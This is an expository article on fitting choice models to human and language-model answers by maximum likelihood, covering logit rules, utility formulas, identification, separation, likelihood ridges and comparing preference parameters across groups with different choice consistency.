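# Fitting choice models to human and language-model responses by maximum likelihood, and comparing preference parameters across groups

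## How a choice model is fitted by maximum likelihood

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability that someone will pick each option on a menu. Its inputs are the features of the options, such as a price or a chance of winning, and a few numbers, called parameters, that describe the chooser. Economists and psychologists fit these models to people's choices to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how much a person dislikes risk, how much more they weigh losses than gains, or how much money an hour of travel time is worth to them. In recent years, researchers have given large language models the same menus and fitted the same formulas to their answers. The usual method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable.

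Most of this work aims to compare the preferences of two groups that answer the same menus, such as a few hundred people and a language model that a researcher queries repeatedly. Raw choice frequencies are not enough for this comparison. If one group takes a gamble 20% of the time and the other 35%, the second group may like risk more or may answer more haphazardly, and we can't predict from either percentage what would happen on another menu. Fitting a choice model reduces each group's answers to a few parameter estimates, which we can then compare.

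### From utilities to probabilities

One menu offers a choice between a 50% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing) and a sure $40. A second menu offers the same gamble or a sure $30. A group answers each menu 20 times and takes the gamble 4 times in the first and 8 times in the second. The gamble pays $50 on average, so the group gives up expected money to avoid risk.

The model first needs a formula for utility. Suppose the utility of a sum x is x^rho, where rho sets the curvature of utility, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. With rho = 0.5, the $100 prize has utility 10, so the gamble has utility 5. The sure $40 has utility 6.32 and the sure $30 has utility 5.48. The sure sum therefore has higher utility than the gamble in both menus, by 1.32 and 0.48.

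If choice simply followed utility, this group would never gamble. The second ingredient, the logit choice rule, allows for the fact that it sometimes does:

log-odds of taking the gamble = s × (utility of the gamble − utility of the sure sum)

or, as a probability, P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × difference)). Here s is the choice sensitivity. At s = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as s grows the option with the higher utility wins almost always. With rho = 0.5 and s = 1 the rule gives gamble probabilities of 0.21 and 0.38, or about 4.2 and 7.7 gambles in 20. Utility has no natural unit, so s means something only beside the utility formula that it multiplies.

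The logit rule can be derived from the theory of random utility, which builds on an idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927 he proposed that a person who compares two things draws a value for each at random around a fixed mean, then picks the higher. McFadden's (1976) survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes each option's utility as a systematic part plus a random error. Normally distributed errors, which Thurstone assumed, lead to the probit model. Errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, lead exactly to the logit rule, and McFadden reports that no other independent and identically distributed errors do. The sensitivity s is then the inverse of the errors' spread. In practice the logit and probit curves are so alike that the choice between them seldom matters.

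McFadden also points out that a single chooser who redraws utilities at each question produces the same choice probabilities as a population of people with fixed but differing utilities, each asked once. If 20 people are each asked once and four gamble, it could be that everyone gambles a fifth of the time, or that four people always gamble on this menu and sixteen never do. This equivalence matters a good deal when one of the groups is a language model.

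With more than two options, the logit rule gives the probability of choosing each as exp(s × its utility) divided by the sum of that expression over the whole menu. This rule assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. In McFadden's counterexample, a child chooses a pony and a bicycle equally often. If a second bicycle in another colour is added, one would expect the child to choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time, but the logit rule predicts a third for each option. This problem does not arise in studies with only two-option menus.

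### The log-likelihood and its peak

For any candidate pair of rho and s, the model gives a probability for every answer the group actually gave. Multiplying the 40 probabilities gives the likelihood. The product is tiny, so in practice one adds logarithms instead. With n answers to a menu, of which Y are for the gamble, the log-likelihood is

sum over menus of [ Y × ln P + (n − Y) × ln(1 − P) ]

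For rho = 0.5 and s = 1, the log-likelihood is 4 ln 0.21 + 16 ln 0.79 + 8 ln 0.38 + 12 ln 0.62, or about −23.5. A risk-neutral chooser (rho = 1) with s = 0.05 would take the gamble with probabilities 0.62 and 0.73, and the log-likelihood falls to about −35.7. This difference of about 12 means that the answers are some 200,000 times less probable under the second pair of parameter values. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimate the risk aversion of twelve language models from choices between investment portfolios. They maximise this same grouped expression for models such as GPT-4o, whose internals they cannot inspect.

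| rho | s | P(gamble) against $40 | P(gamble) against $30 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.73 | −35.7 |
| any | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −27.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −24.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 | −23.49 |
| 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −23.47 |

Fitting the model means finding the values of rho and s that maximize the log-likelihood. Newton's method starts from a guess, measures the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood there, moves to where a parabola with that slope and curvature would peak, and repeats until the steps become negligible. In our example, the log-likelihood increases with both parameters at the starting guess of rho = 0.5 and s = 1. One step of a common variant, which uses the expected curvature, leads to rho = 0.521 and s = 1.04, and the search settles at about 0.519 and 1.045. There the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies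 of 0.20 and 0.40, because the model has two free parameters and only two frequencies to fit. With more menus than parameters, the model generally cannot match every frequency exactly.

When utility is a weighted sum of the options' features, the log-likelihood is strictly concave, as McFadden notes, so it has a single peak and any peak the search finds is the maximum. Croissant (2020), in the documentation for *mlogit*, a widely used R package, shows a nine-parameter model of travel choices that converges in six iterations. If a parameter appears in an exponent, as rho does, the log-likelihood may have several local peaks, so careful researchers start the search from several places.

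### How firmly the data fix the values

Parameter estimates are more precise when the log-likelihood falls away steeply around its peak. The matrix of second derivatives at the peak is called the Hessian. Reversing its sign and inverting it gives a matrix whose diagonal holds the estimates' variances, and the standard errors are the square roots of these variances. For our 40 answers, the standard errors are 0.09 for rho and 0.42 for s. The customary 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.34 to 0.69 for rho and from 0.2 to 1.9 for s. Ten times as many answers in the same proportions would shrink both intervals by a factor of about three.

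The quantity of interest is often a function of the fitted numbers. The delta method approximates its standard error by multiplying the fitted number's standard error by the function's slope. For example, a group with rho = 0.52 values the gamble the same as a sure $26, with a standard error of about $6, because 26^0.52 is half of 100^0.52. Buchanan and Foster need the method because their risk-aversion parameter is a ratio of two fitted slopes, but they warn against relying on it when the denominator may be close to zero.

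The curvature at the peak describes the log-likelihood only near that point, though, and the surface need not be symmetric. If rho is set to 0.1 and s is refitted to 1.35, the log-likelihood drops only from −23.5 to −24.3. A chooser with these values barely distinguishes $30 from $40 and should gamble 29% and 30% of the time on the two menus. The group gambled 20% and 40% of the time, but 20 answers per menu are too few to tell those patterns apart. So although rho = 0.52 fits best and the standard error suggests a symmetric range around it, the data rule out values much above 0.62 but hardly constrain rho from below. Adding a third menu with a sure $10 would help, because the chooser with rho = 0.1 would gamble on it about 35% of the time and the one with rho = 0.52 about 90%. In worse cases, no number of answers to the given menus would determine the parameters, a problem studied in the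 theory of identification.

The likelihood-ratio test makes these comparisons formal. The model is fitted twice, once freely and once under a restriction, and the test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the restriction is true and the sample is large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per restriction, so for a single restriction a value above 3.84 is evidence against it at the 5% level. The statistic for rho = 0.1 is 1.7, so we cannot reject that value. Under risk neutrality (rho = 1), the model fits best at s = 0, because any positive sensitivity would make it gamble more than half the time. The log-likelihood is then −27.7 and the statistic is 8.5, so we clearly reject risk neutrality, even though the chi-squared approximation is rough when s is at the edge of its range. Croissant also describes the Wald test,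 which needs only the free fit and compares the estimate with its standard error, and the score test, which needs only the restricted fit and measures how steeply the log-likelihood still rises there.

To test whether two groups share their parameters, one fits the model to both groups together, then to each separately, and tests the gain in log-likelihood. Croissant applies this to 632 decisions by managers of American coal power plants about which technology to use to cut nitrogen oxide emissions. Separate models for publicly owned, regulated and deregulated plants have log-likelihoods that add up to −777.3. A pooled model that lets each group have its own sensitivity but shares the other parameters reaches −808.1. The test statistic is 61.7, and the probability of a value at least this large would be below one in a billion if the groups did share those parameters.

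The formula can also include a term for the difference between groups. In *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007) let rho equal a constant plus an extra term for women. They estimated the constant at 0.83 and the extra term at −0.11, with a standard error of 0.029 for the extra term. The lower rho for women is some evidence that they were more risk averse than men in this sample, though the researchers note that the model doesn't control for anything else that may differ between the sexes.

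Papers usually also report McFadden's pseudo-R2, which is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a baseline model. In McFadden's definition, the baseline has only a constant for each option, so it reproduces each option's overall share of choices and ignores the options' features. Croissant's travel model has a log-likelihood of −1951.3 and a pseudo-R2 of 0.31.

Pseudo-R2 mostly reflects how predictable single answers are. In our example, the fitted model reproduces both observed frequencies exactly, but its pseudo-R2 is only 0.04 against the constant-only baseline, which predicts a 30% chance of gambling on each menu and has a log-likelihood of −24.4. Against a coin-flip baseline, the same fit has a pseudo-R2 of 0.15. A group that chooses almost deterministically can have a value near 1, and a noisier group with the same preferences will have a far lower one. Among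 the language models whose choices Buchanan and Foster sampled, pseudo-R2 ranges from 0.43 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but this difference alone does not show that the utility formula suits one better than the other.

### The utility formulas in common use

Everything so far works with any utility formula. Four families recur in comparisons of people and language models.

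*Power utility* is the function x^rho used in the example. A rho of 1 means risk neutrality, a lower rho means risk aversion, and a higher rho means risk seeking. Many papers instead report 1 − rho, called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is higher for more risk-averse people. Andersen and colleagues, who use the probit rule, estimate rho (their r) at 0.776, with a 95% interval from 0.729 to 0.825, from the choices of students at the University of Central Florida. A student with that rho would value the $100 gamble at about $41 for sure, and so would be close to indifferent on our first menu. Buchanan and Foster use a simpler, related utility function for portfolios, which is expected return minus a penalty proportional to the average squared return. This function is linear in the parameters they estimate, so the likelihood surface still has a single peak.

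*Prospect theory*, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, adds two distortions. People weigh outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss of x has value −lambda × x^rho, where lambda is loss aversion. They also treat a stated probability p as if it were p^gamma / (p^gamma + (1 − p)^gamma)^(1/gamma). A gamma of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged, while a gamma of 0.6 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 19%. Lambda is easiest to see in a 50/50 gamble between a gain G and a loss L. If utility is otherwise linear, the chooser is indifferent when G = lambda × L, so someone with lambda = 2 needs a possible $20 gain to offset a possible $10 loss. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plots this indifference line for several language models and finds that lambda is close to 1, the value that means no loss aversion, for the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. In *The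 psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the fitted values of lambda range from 0.88 to 1.59 across models.

*Inequality aversion* concerns money for oneself and for others. In the usual version, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, the chooser's utility is their own payoff, minus alpha times the amount by which they are behind the other person, minus beta times the amount by which they are ahead. If the options are $50 each, or $60 for the chooser and $20 for the other person, the first has utility 50 and the second has utility 60 − 40 × beta, so a chooser with beta above 0.25 prefers the equal split. Alpha cannot be estimated from menus in which the chooser is always ahead.

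*Linear utility over attributes* is the standard model in market research and health economics. Utility is a weighted sum of a product's features, including its price, and the willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of a dollar. If an hour of travel lowers utility by 1.5 and a dollar of cost lowers it by 0.05, saving an hour is worth $30. Croissant's estimates for travellers between Ontario and Quebec are $23 an hour by train, $30 by car and $37 by air. Sensitivity multiplies both weights and cancels in the ratio, so money values are useful for comparing groups. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) propose random utility as a framework for language models that shop on a user's behalf, and point to a first application that estimates willingness to pay for features of hotel rooms.

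### Where the answers come from

Studies of people give each participant many menus. In the experiment that Andersen and colleagues analyse, 158 students made 60 choices each, and the experimenters paid out 3 of the 60, drawn at random, so that any choice could affect the payment. One student's 60 answers are not independent, because they all depend on that student's tastes. Andersen and colleagues describe the standard correction, which is to cluster the standard errors by person.

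Surveys about products rarely pay respondents according to their choices, and there are usually too many possible pairs of products to ask about them all. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) uses the example of a medicine with five attributes, including efficacy and price, each with two or three levels. This gives 108 possible medicines and 5,778 possible pairs. The guide uses an algorithm to pick 16 menus that should make the variances of the estimates as small as possible, based on rough values from a pilot survey, and splits the menus between two blocks of respondents. Smaller variance was also the reason to prefer the sure $10 in our example.

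Sending the same prompt to a language model many times is the counterpart of asking many people. The model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score and draws its answer at random from the resulting probabilities. A setting called decoding temperature controls how random the draw is. This setting has to stay fixed because doubling it halves the sensitivity s that the fit recovers from one-word answers. At temperature zero, the model returns its top answer practically every time, so the frequencies are all 0 or 1 and the log-likelihood may keep rising as s goes to infinity.

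Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1, switch off the filter that would discard improbable words, and ask for a single letter, A or B. Each query runs in a fresh session, so earlier menus can't influence it. They also present every menu twice, with the two options swapped, because many models tend to choose a particular label or position regardless of the option it holds. They choose 400 of the 13,596 usable pairs of portfolios for the commercial models, using much the same kind of algorithm as in the medicine survey.

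Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, collected human and language-model choices on the same gambles. They queried 20 language models ten times per prompt at temperature 1, excluded replies that contained no valid choice, and found that using 50 draws instead of ten changed little. They also recruited 360 Americans through the online panel Prolific, paid them an average of $24 an hour, and treated them as one population. They then fitted prospect theory with every parameter bounded between 0.01 and 1,000, so that the estimated sensitivity of a near-deterministic model could not grow without limit.

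Human and model responses carry different information even when there are equally many of each. In a human sample, the standard error clustered by person measures how much the estimate would vary if different people had taken part. Repeated draws from one prompt are independent, and a researcher can shrink their standard error as far as the budget allows by drawing more, but that standard error does not measure how much the estimate would change if the same gamble were reworded or its options reordered. Ge and colleagues therefore varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and the explanation they asked for. The models not trained for mathematical reasoning changed their choices considerably in response to all three, and were more sensitive than the human participants to order and framing.

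## Theory: which parameters choices can determine

A fitting program returns an estimate for every parameter, even those the choices contain no information about. Before comparing two groups' estimates, we need to know whether the formula and the menus can determine the parameters. A parameter is *identifiable* if different values of it always imply different choice probabilities on some menu in the design. This depends on both the formula and the menus, and it assumes unlimited answers. An identifiable parameter can still be *weakly identified*, meaning that the available answers barely constrain it.

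Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, illustrate non-identifiability with a model of short-term memory. A person recalls a word if their memory of it is intact, with probability I, or if they reconstruct a damaged memory, with probability R. The predicted recall rate is I + (1 − I) × R. A rate of 90% fits I = 0.9 with R = 0, but also I = 0 with R = 0.9, or I = 0.5 with R = 0.8, and no number of recall trials can distinguish these combinations. They add that a model can be identifiable in general but not for a particular set of data, for instance when someone performs perfectly. They call a model "sloppy" if its parameters are identifiable but changes in some can largely offset changes in others.

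### Parameters that enter only as a product

The logit rule multiplies every utility difference by s, so choices determine the product of s and utility but not either factor separately. If we double a traveller's weights for time and cost and halve s, every choice probability stays the same. Software for linear models therefore usually sets s to 1, and each weight it reports is the product of the sensitivity and the underlying weight.

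Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a utility function without assuming a formula for it. They also need a convention because, as they point out, choices alone cannot separate the utility function from the scale of the errors (the inverse of s). They set utility to 0 at the lowest payoff and 1 at the highest, then let the error scale vary. The same problem arises in machine learning when researchers infer a reward function, which scores outcomes, from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave the temperature out of their choice rule because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature.

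With power utility, the convention is the unit of money, which is easy to overlook. Converting dollars to cents multiplies every utility by 100^rho, so s must shrink by the same factor to keep the probabilities unchanged. If two groups both have s = 1 in dollars, the group with rho = 0.5 has s = 0.10 in cents and the group with rho = 0.3 has s = 0.25. Their sensitivities are equal in dollars but differ by a factor of 2.5 in cents, while each group's rho is the same in either unit.

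Choices may also determine only the product of s and the loss-aversion parameter, lambda. This happens if every outcome is a loss, as in a choice between a sure loss of $40 and a 50% chance of losing $100. With rho = 0.5 the utilities are −6.32 × lambda and −5 × lambda, so the log-odds of gambling are s × lambda × 1.32. A chooser with s = 1 and lambda = 2 gambles 93% of the time, and so does one with s = 2 and lambda = 1, or with s = 0.5 and lambda = 4. Adding more pure-loss menus does not separate s from lambda, because lambda multiplies every utility on them. On pure-gain menus, lambda does not appear in the utilities.

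A study that uses both gain menus and loss menus can estimate s from the gain menus and s × lambda from the loss menus, then divide to get lambda. This works only if people are equally sensitive in both domains. If a group weighs losses and gains equally but answers loss questions more carefully, with s = 1.5 instead of 1, the division wrongly gives lambda = 1.5. Mixed gambles are safer. Suppose people can accept an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $10, or reject it and get nothing. With linear utility, the log-odds of accepting are s × (10 − 5 × lambda). A group that accepts half the time must have lambda = 2, whatever its sensitivity. Menus with at least two different ratios of gain to loss determine both parameters.

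### Choosers who never waver

Consider a group that always takes the earlier gamble, a 50% chance of $100, over a sure $30 but never over a sure $40. The gamble has higher utility than $30 if 100^rho / 2 exceeds 30^rho, which requires rho above ln 2 / ln(100/30) = 0.576. The sure $40 has higher utility than the gamble if rho is below ln 2 / ln(100/40) = 0.756. Any value of rho between these limits explains every answer.

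The answers place no upper limit on the sensitivity s. With rho = 0.65 and 20 answers per menu, the log-likelihood is −13.2 at s = 1, −0.4 at s = 5 and −0.005 at s = 10. As s grows, it approaches zero, the logarithm of probability 1, but never reaches it, so s has no maximum-likelihood estimate. The same is true for every other rho inside the interval. A program that stops at some large s will still print a single rho, here about 0.66, because that value puts the two menus about equally far from indifference. This number depends on the logit curve, so the group's answers are evidence for it over 0.60 or 0.70 only if we have independent reason to trust the curve.

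Statisticians call this situation separation, and it is familiar from logistic regression. Under Chen and Liu's general condition, it occurs when some admissible utility function ranks the chosen option at least as high as the rejected one on every menu, and strictly higher on at least one. The estimated sensitivity then rises to whatever bound the researcher has set. They also describe the opposite extreme, where no admissible utility function gives the chosen options a higher total utility than the rejected ones. The best fit is then s = 0, and the model makes every answer a coin flip. This happened when we imposed risk neutrality on the group that gambled 4 and 8 times out of 20.

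Separation is common in real data. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) estimates the risk preferences of 253 Danish adults from choices between pairs of gambles, collected by Steffen Andersen and colleagues. It uses the coefficient of relative risk aversion r = 1 − rho, with utility x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or the logarithm of x at r = 1. Dividing by 1 − r keeps utility increasing in money when r exceeds 1. Thirty-eight of the 253 adults made only choices consistent with this formula, so their answers put no upper limit on s.

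The menus also limit which values of r can be estimated. Across the 36 pairs that involve a trade-off, the r that makes a chooser indifferent ranges from −1.84 to 2.21. Fourteen participants chose so uniformly that any r beyond one end of the range on their menus explains their answers. Keffert and Schweizer warn that estimates outside the range come from the functional form of the noise and deserve little trust. Three other participants always took the safer option, and took the smaller sum when both options were certain. The model fits these choices perfectly if the participants are infinitely risk-seeking and always choose the option they like less. Three more reported indifference on every pair, which is consistent with random choice at any r.

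Language models that return the same answer every time pose the same problem. Ge and colleagues capped the sensitivity parameter, and an estimate at that cap means only that the language model was very consistent on those menus. Occasional inconsistency is informative because a 60 to 40 split shows how close two utilities are, whereas an answer that never varies shows only which is higher. Knox and colleagues prove a related result for reward learning, where the usual choice rule compares the summed rewards of two short stretches of behaviour. If choices under that rule contain no noise, they are not guaranteed to reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one.

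### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

A higher r should make a chooser more likely to take a sure sum over a gamble, but in the standard logit model it does so only up to a point. One example is the choice between a sure $20 and an even chance of $10 or $60, with s fixed at 100.

| r | Sure sum worth the same as the gamble | s × utility difference in favour of $20 | P(sure $20) |
|---|---|---|---|
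| 1.5 | $20.2 | −0.19 | 0.45 |
| 1.85 | $17.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | $17.1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 3 | $13.9 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 4 | $12.6 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The gamble's value in money falls steadily as r rises. But above r = 1.85, the difference in utility between the $20 and the gamble shrinks, because a higher r compresses all the utilities towards zero, and the predicted probability of taking the $20 falls back towards 50%. A group that takes the $20 in 53% of its answers could therefore have r = 1.54 or r = 3. A group that takes it in 95% of its answers gets an estimate of r = 1.85, because no value of r predicts more than 71%.

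Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that this happens on every menu where one option is riskier and neither is better for everybody. The predicted probability of gambling keeps falling as r grows only if the gamble's utility minus the sure sum's utility keeps falling too. That difference is negative for a sufficiently risk-averse chooser. But for payoffs above 1, every utility goes to zero as r grows, so the difference must rise back towards zero, and the probability of gambling rises with it. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by moving the turning point towards the r at which the chooser is indifferent. On the four even-chance menus in the Danish experiment, the turning points lie between r = 0.29 and r = 0.61, below the average r estimated for the sample.

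Their remedy is a *random parameter model*, which moves the noise into r. For each question, the chooser draws a value of r at random around a fixed centre, then takes the better option for that value without error. The $20 is better whenever the draw exceeds 1.52, so the probability of taking it rises with the centre. If the draws follow a logistic distribution with about the same spread as the one they estimate for the Danes, the probability is 0.77 for a centre of 2 and 0.98 for a centre of 3. But the model rules out choices that are wrong for every r, such as taking a sure 2,000 kroner over a sure 4,000, and people do make such choices. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small "tremble" probability that a chooser picks the opposite of what they intended.

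When all 253 participants share one set of parameters, the estimate of r is 0.66 under the standard logit and 0.75 under the random parameter model. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester call the gap a bias in the logit estimates. Its direction and its growth with risk aversion match their theory, though nobody knows the participants' true r. The logit's fitted s changes far more, from 0.275 for the full sample to 4.6 for the more risk-averse half and 129 for the most risk-averse fifth. The corresponding precision in the random parameter model stays between 2.5 and 2.9. The rise in s mostly offsets the shrinking of utility at high r, so it would be a mistake to read it as greater consistency.

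Keffert and Schweizer accept much of this criticism but think the demand for monotone probabilities goes too far. In their example, one option pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal chances, and the other pays 4 with a chance of one third and 10 otherwise. An extremely risk-averse person looks only at the worst outcome, which is 4 in both cases, and so is nearly indifferent. The preference for the second option is strongest at about r = 6 and weakens as r rises further, so a choice probability that falls back towards one half may be a sensible prediction. Keffert and Schweizer would require monotone probabilities only on menus where the strength of preference rises with r. They measure this strength by the amount of money one would have to add to the worse option to make it as good as the better one.

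The standard logit on expected utility still fails under this relaxation, because it also fails on menus that pair a sure sum with a gamble, and these menus always meet the stricter condition for inclusion. In our example, the sum that must be added to the gamble rises from $1.93 at r = 2 to about $4.50 at r = 3, while the predicted share of sure choices falls. Keffert and Schweizer propose replacing the utility difference in the logit rule with this sum, which makes the probabilities monotone on all such menus.

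The practical damage depends on how the researcher treats s. If s is free, it can offset the shrinking utilities. In our example, raising it from 100 to about 630 brings the prediction at r = 3 back to 0.70. Keffert and Schweizer estimated r separately for each Dane under five models of noise, once with individual sensitivities and tremble rates and once with common ones. With individual values, the five models gave similar estimates, especially inside the range that the menus cover. With common values, the standard logit compressed everyone's r into the range from −1 to 1. Switching from individual to common values changed the estimate by less than 0.2 for only 89 of the 253 people under the standard logit, compared with at least 199 under each of the other four models. Using theory and simulation, Conte and Hey (2026) similarly find in *REDRUM* that a jointly estimated sensitivity absorbs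 changes in the scale of utility, and that distortions can arise when a common error scale covers tasks whose utilities have different effective scales.

The standard logit is therefore usable if each group has its own s and the menus differ enough to identify it. With one menu, a free s would only replace two candidate values of r with a continuum, since every r above 1.52 could produce a 70% share of sure choices for some value of s.

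### Ridges in the likelihood surface

Most practical trouble comes from parameters that can compensate for one another. In the earlier example, the group chose the $100 gamble over $40 in 4 of 20 choices and over $30 in 8 of 20. When we fitted rho and s, we assumed that the group weighted the 50% chance as exactly 50%. If we also allow probability weighting (gamma), the model has three parameters to fit two frequencies, and many combinations fit perfectly.

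| gamma | rho, refitted | s, refitted | Log-likelihood, rho and s refitted | Log-likelihood, rho and s held at 0.52 and 1.05 | P(gamble), 10% chance of $100 against $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.05 | −23.5 | −23.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | −23.5 | −26.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.11 | −23.5 | −41.8 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the group's caution comes from strongly curved utility. In the last row, utility is almost linear, and the caution comes from treating a 50% chance as if it were 27%. These are quite different psychological descriptions, but they imply the same choices on the two menus. In all three rows, the gamble is worth about $26, and each extra dollar in the sure sum lowers the log-odds of gambling by about 0.1. The answers determine only these two quantities. The parameter combinations that share them form a ridge, a line along which the likelihood surface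 is level or nearly so.

The sensitivity s changes along the ridge because curvature affects how much utility a dollar adds. Near a payoff of m, one more dollar adds about rho × m^(rho − 1) units of utility. At $35, that is 0.09 units when rho is 0.52 and 0.89 units when rho is 0.97, so s must fall by a factor of almost ten to compensate. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, show more generally that estimates of the choice-rule and preference parameters depend on each other, which makes both harder to interpret. They also find that suitable changes to a model's assumptions can reduce the dependence.

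If losses get a separate curvature, loss aversion trades off against it, which creates another ridge in the likelihood. The disutility of a loss L is lambda times L raised to that curvature. If every loss in the design is the same size, this is a single number and the two parameters are not identifiable. With losses between $10 and $20 they are identifiable but hard to tell apart. A chooser with lambda = 2 and curvature 1 assigns disutilities of 20 and 40 to losses of $10 and $20, and a chooser with lambda = 2.6 and curvature 0.9 assigns 20.7 and 38.5. A 30% difference in loss aversion changes the disutilities by no more than 4%. Spektor and Kellen cite earlier work by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, who found the two parameters extremely hard to recover from simulated choices and responded by making losses and gains share one curvature. That makes lambda estimable, but its estimate then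 absorbs any real difference in curvature between gains and losses.

Two common ways to plot the likelihood for one parameter can give opposite impressions. A *slice* holds the other parameters at their best-fitting values, while a *profile* refits them at each value of the plotted parameter. In the table, the log-likelihood along the slice falls by 3.2 between gamma = 1 and gamma = 0.6. If we treated this drop as a likelihood-ratio test, the statistic would be 6.4 and we would wrongly reject gamma = 0.6. The profile is completely flat, as it should be, because the data contain no information about gamma.

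To draw a profile, one fixes the parameter at each of perhaps 30 values, refits all the others and plots the resulting log-likelihood. The profile follows the crest of the ridge, whereas a slice, which leaves the other parameters fixed, cuts across it. Because refitting can only raise the log-likelihood, the profile always lies on or above the slice. A flat slice therefore means a flat profile, but the profile may be flat or steep when the slice is steep. The values at which the profile lies within 1.92 of its peak, half the chi-squared threshold of 3.84, form an approximate 95% interval. Unlike an interval from standard errors, this one can be lopsided or open at one end.

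The Hessian can reveal the same problem, but only near the estimate. On an exactly level ridge it has no inverse, so standard errors do not exist, although software may still report some because of rounding. On a nearly level ridge the standard errors are large and the estimates are strongly correlated. The Hessian cannot reveal a second peak elsewhere. Keffert and Schweizer plot the log-likelihood for one Dane under a model that compares the gambles' values in money. The curve has a local peak near r = 1 and a higher one at 3.23. This person's answers imply an r above 1.16 in three of the four blocks of questions and between 0.15 and 0.65 in the fourth, so 3.23 is an odd summary of them. The higher peak arises because this model, too, has non-monotone predictions on most of the menus.

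### More answers or new menus

If two sets of parameter values predict the same probabilities on every menu in the design, collecting more answers to those menus cannot distinguish them. Chen and Liu give a condition for a unique estimate. They represent each menu by a row of numbers, the differences between the two options' chances of paying each amount. If the design contains N different payoffs, including zero, the estimate is unique when N − 1 of these rows are linearly independent and the best-fitting s is above zero. Repeating a question duplicates an existing row, so it does not increase the number of independent rows.

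Our two menus contain four payoffs ($0, $30, $40 and $100) and supply two independent rows, one too few to determine the utilities without further assumptions. They determine rho and s only because we assumed that utility is a power function. A menu offering a sure $30 or an even chance of $40 would supply the missing row. A menu with a new payoff, such as a sure $35, would add a row but also another unknown utility. Under the power formula, new payoffs add no unknowns and can be very informative.

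The kind of menu needed depends on the failure. Mixed gambles separate lambda from s. For the group that never wavers, a sure $35 would split the interval for rho at 0.660, and either answer would rule out about half of it. Separating probability weighting from curvature requires gambles with different probabilities. When a 10% chance of $100 is offered against $5, the three parameter sets predict that the gamble is chosen about 4, 12 and 16 times in 20 (last column of the table). No menu can separate utility weights from s, so the only solution is to report quantities in which s cancels, such as willingness to pay.

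More answers help slowly when identification is weak but not absent. They cannot replace a variety of menus when the goal is to estimate how preferences are distributed across a whole population. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Random utility models with ordered types and domains*, study populations in which each type of person has a fixed place on a scale such as risk aversion. There, a two-option menu shows the share of people on either side of one threshold. If our 4 in 20 and 8 in 20 came from a large population whose members choose without error, 20% would have rho above 0.756, another 20% between 0.576 and 0.756, and the remaining 60% below 0.576. Asking more people would make these shares more precise but would not show how the 60% are spread. A menu with a sure $10 would divide them at 0.301.

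Instead of redesigning the menus, one can add outside information statistically. A prior distribution gives more weight to parameter values that earlier studies found, and estimating many people jointly moves each person's estimate towards the group's. Both methods prevent absurd values. But along a flat ridge, the prior rather than the choices determines the estimate, and two groups fitted with the same prior may look more alike than they are. Spektor and Kellen tested such priors in simulations and found that they did not reliably improve the recovery of known parameters, whereas small changes to the experiment clearly did.

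Researchers can look for these problems before collecting data. Broomell and Kusuma propose measuring how much a model's predicted choices change with each parameter under a given set of menus. They apply this to prospect theory and find that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and that which values are easier depends on the design. Algorithms that pick menus for precise estimates also use how predicted choices change with the parameters. If people and a language model have very different parameter values, menus chosen around one group's values may be uninformative about the other's.

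## Theory: comparing groups that choose with different consistency

Suppose two groups of travellers share the weights from our earlier example, −1.5 for an hour of travel and −0.05 for a dollar of cost, but one group has s = 1 and the other has s = 3. Software reports each weight multiplied by s, so the estimates are −1.5 and −0.05 for the first group and −4.5 and −0.15 for the second. With enough answers, a standard test would find both differences highly significant. The second group only chooses more consistently, but a reader might conclude that it dislikes travel time three times as much and cares three times as much about cost.

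Power utility has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The estimates of rho are comparable if each group has its own s, but if the researcher gives both groups the same s, a difference in consistency will show up in rho. For the group that gambled on 20% and 40% of its answers, we estimated rho = 0.52 and s = 1.05. A group with the same rho and three times the sensitivity would gamble only 2% and 23% of the time. If we fit this second group with s held at 1.05, its estimated rho is about 0.44, which makes it look more risk averse than it is.

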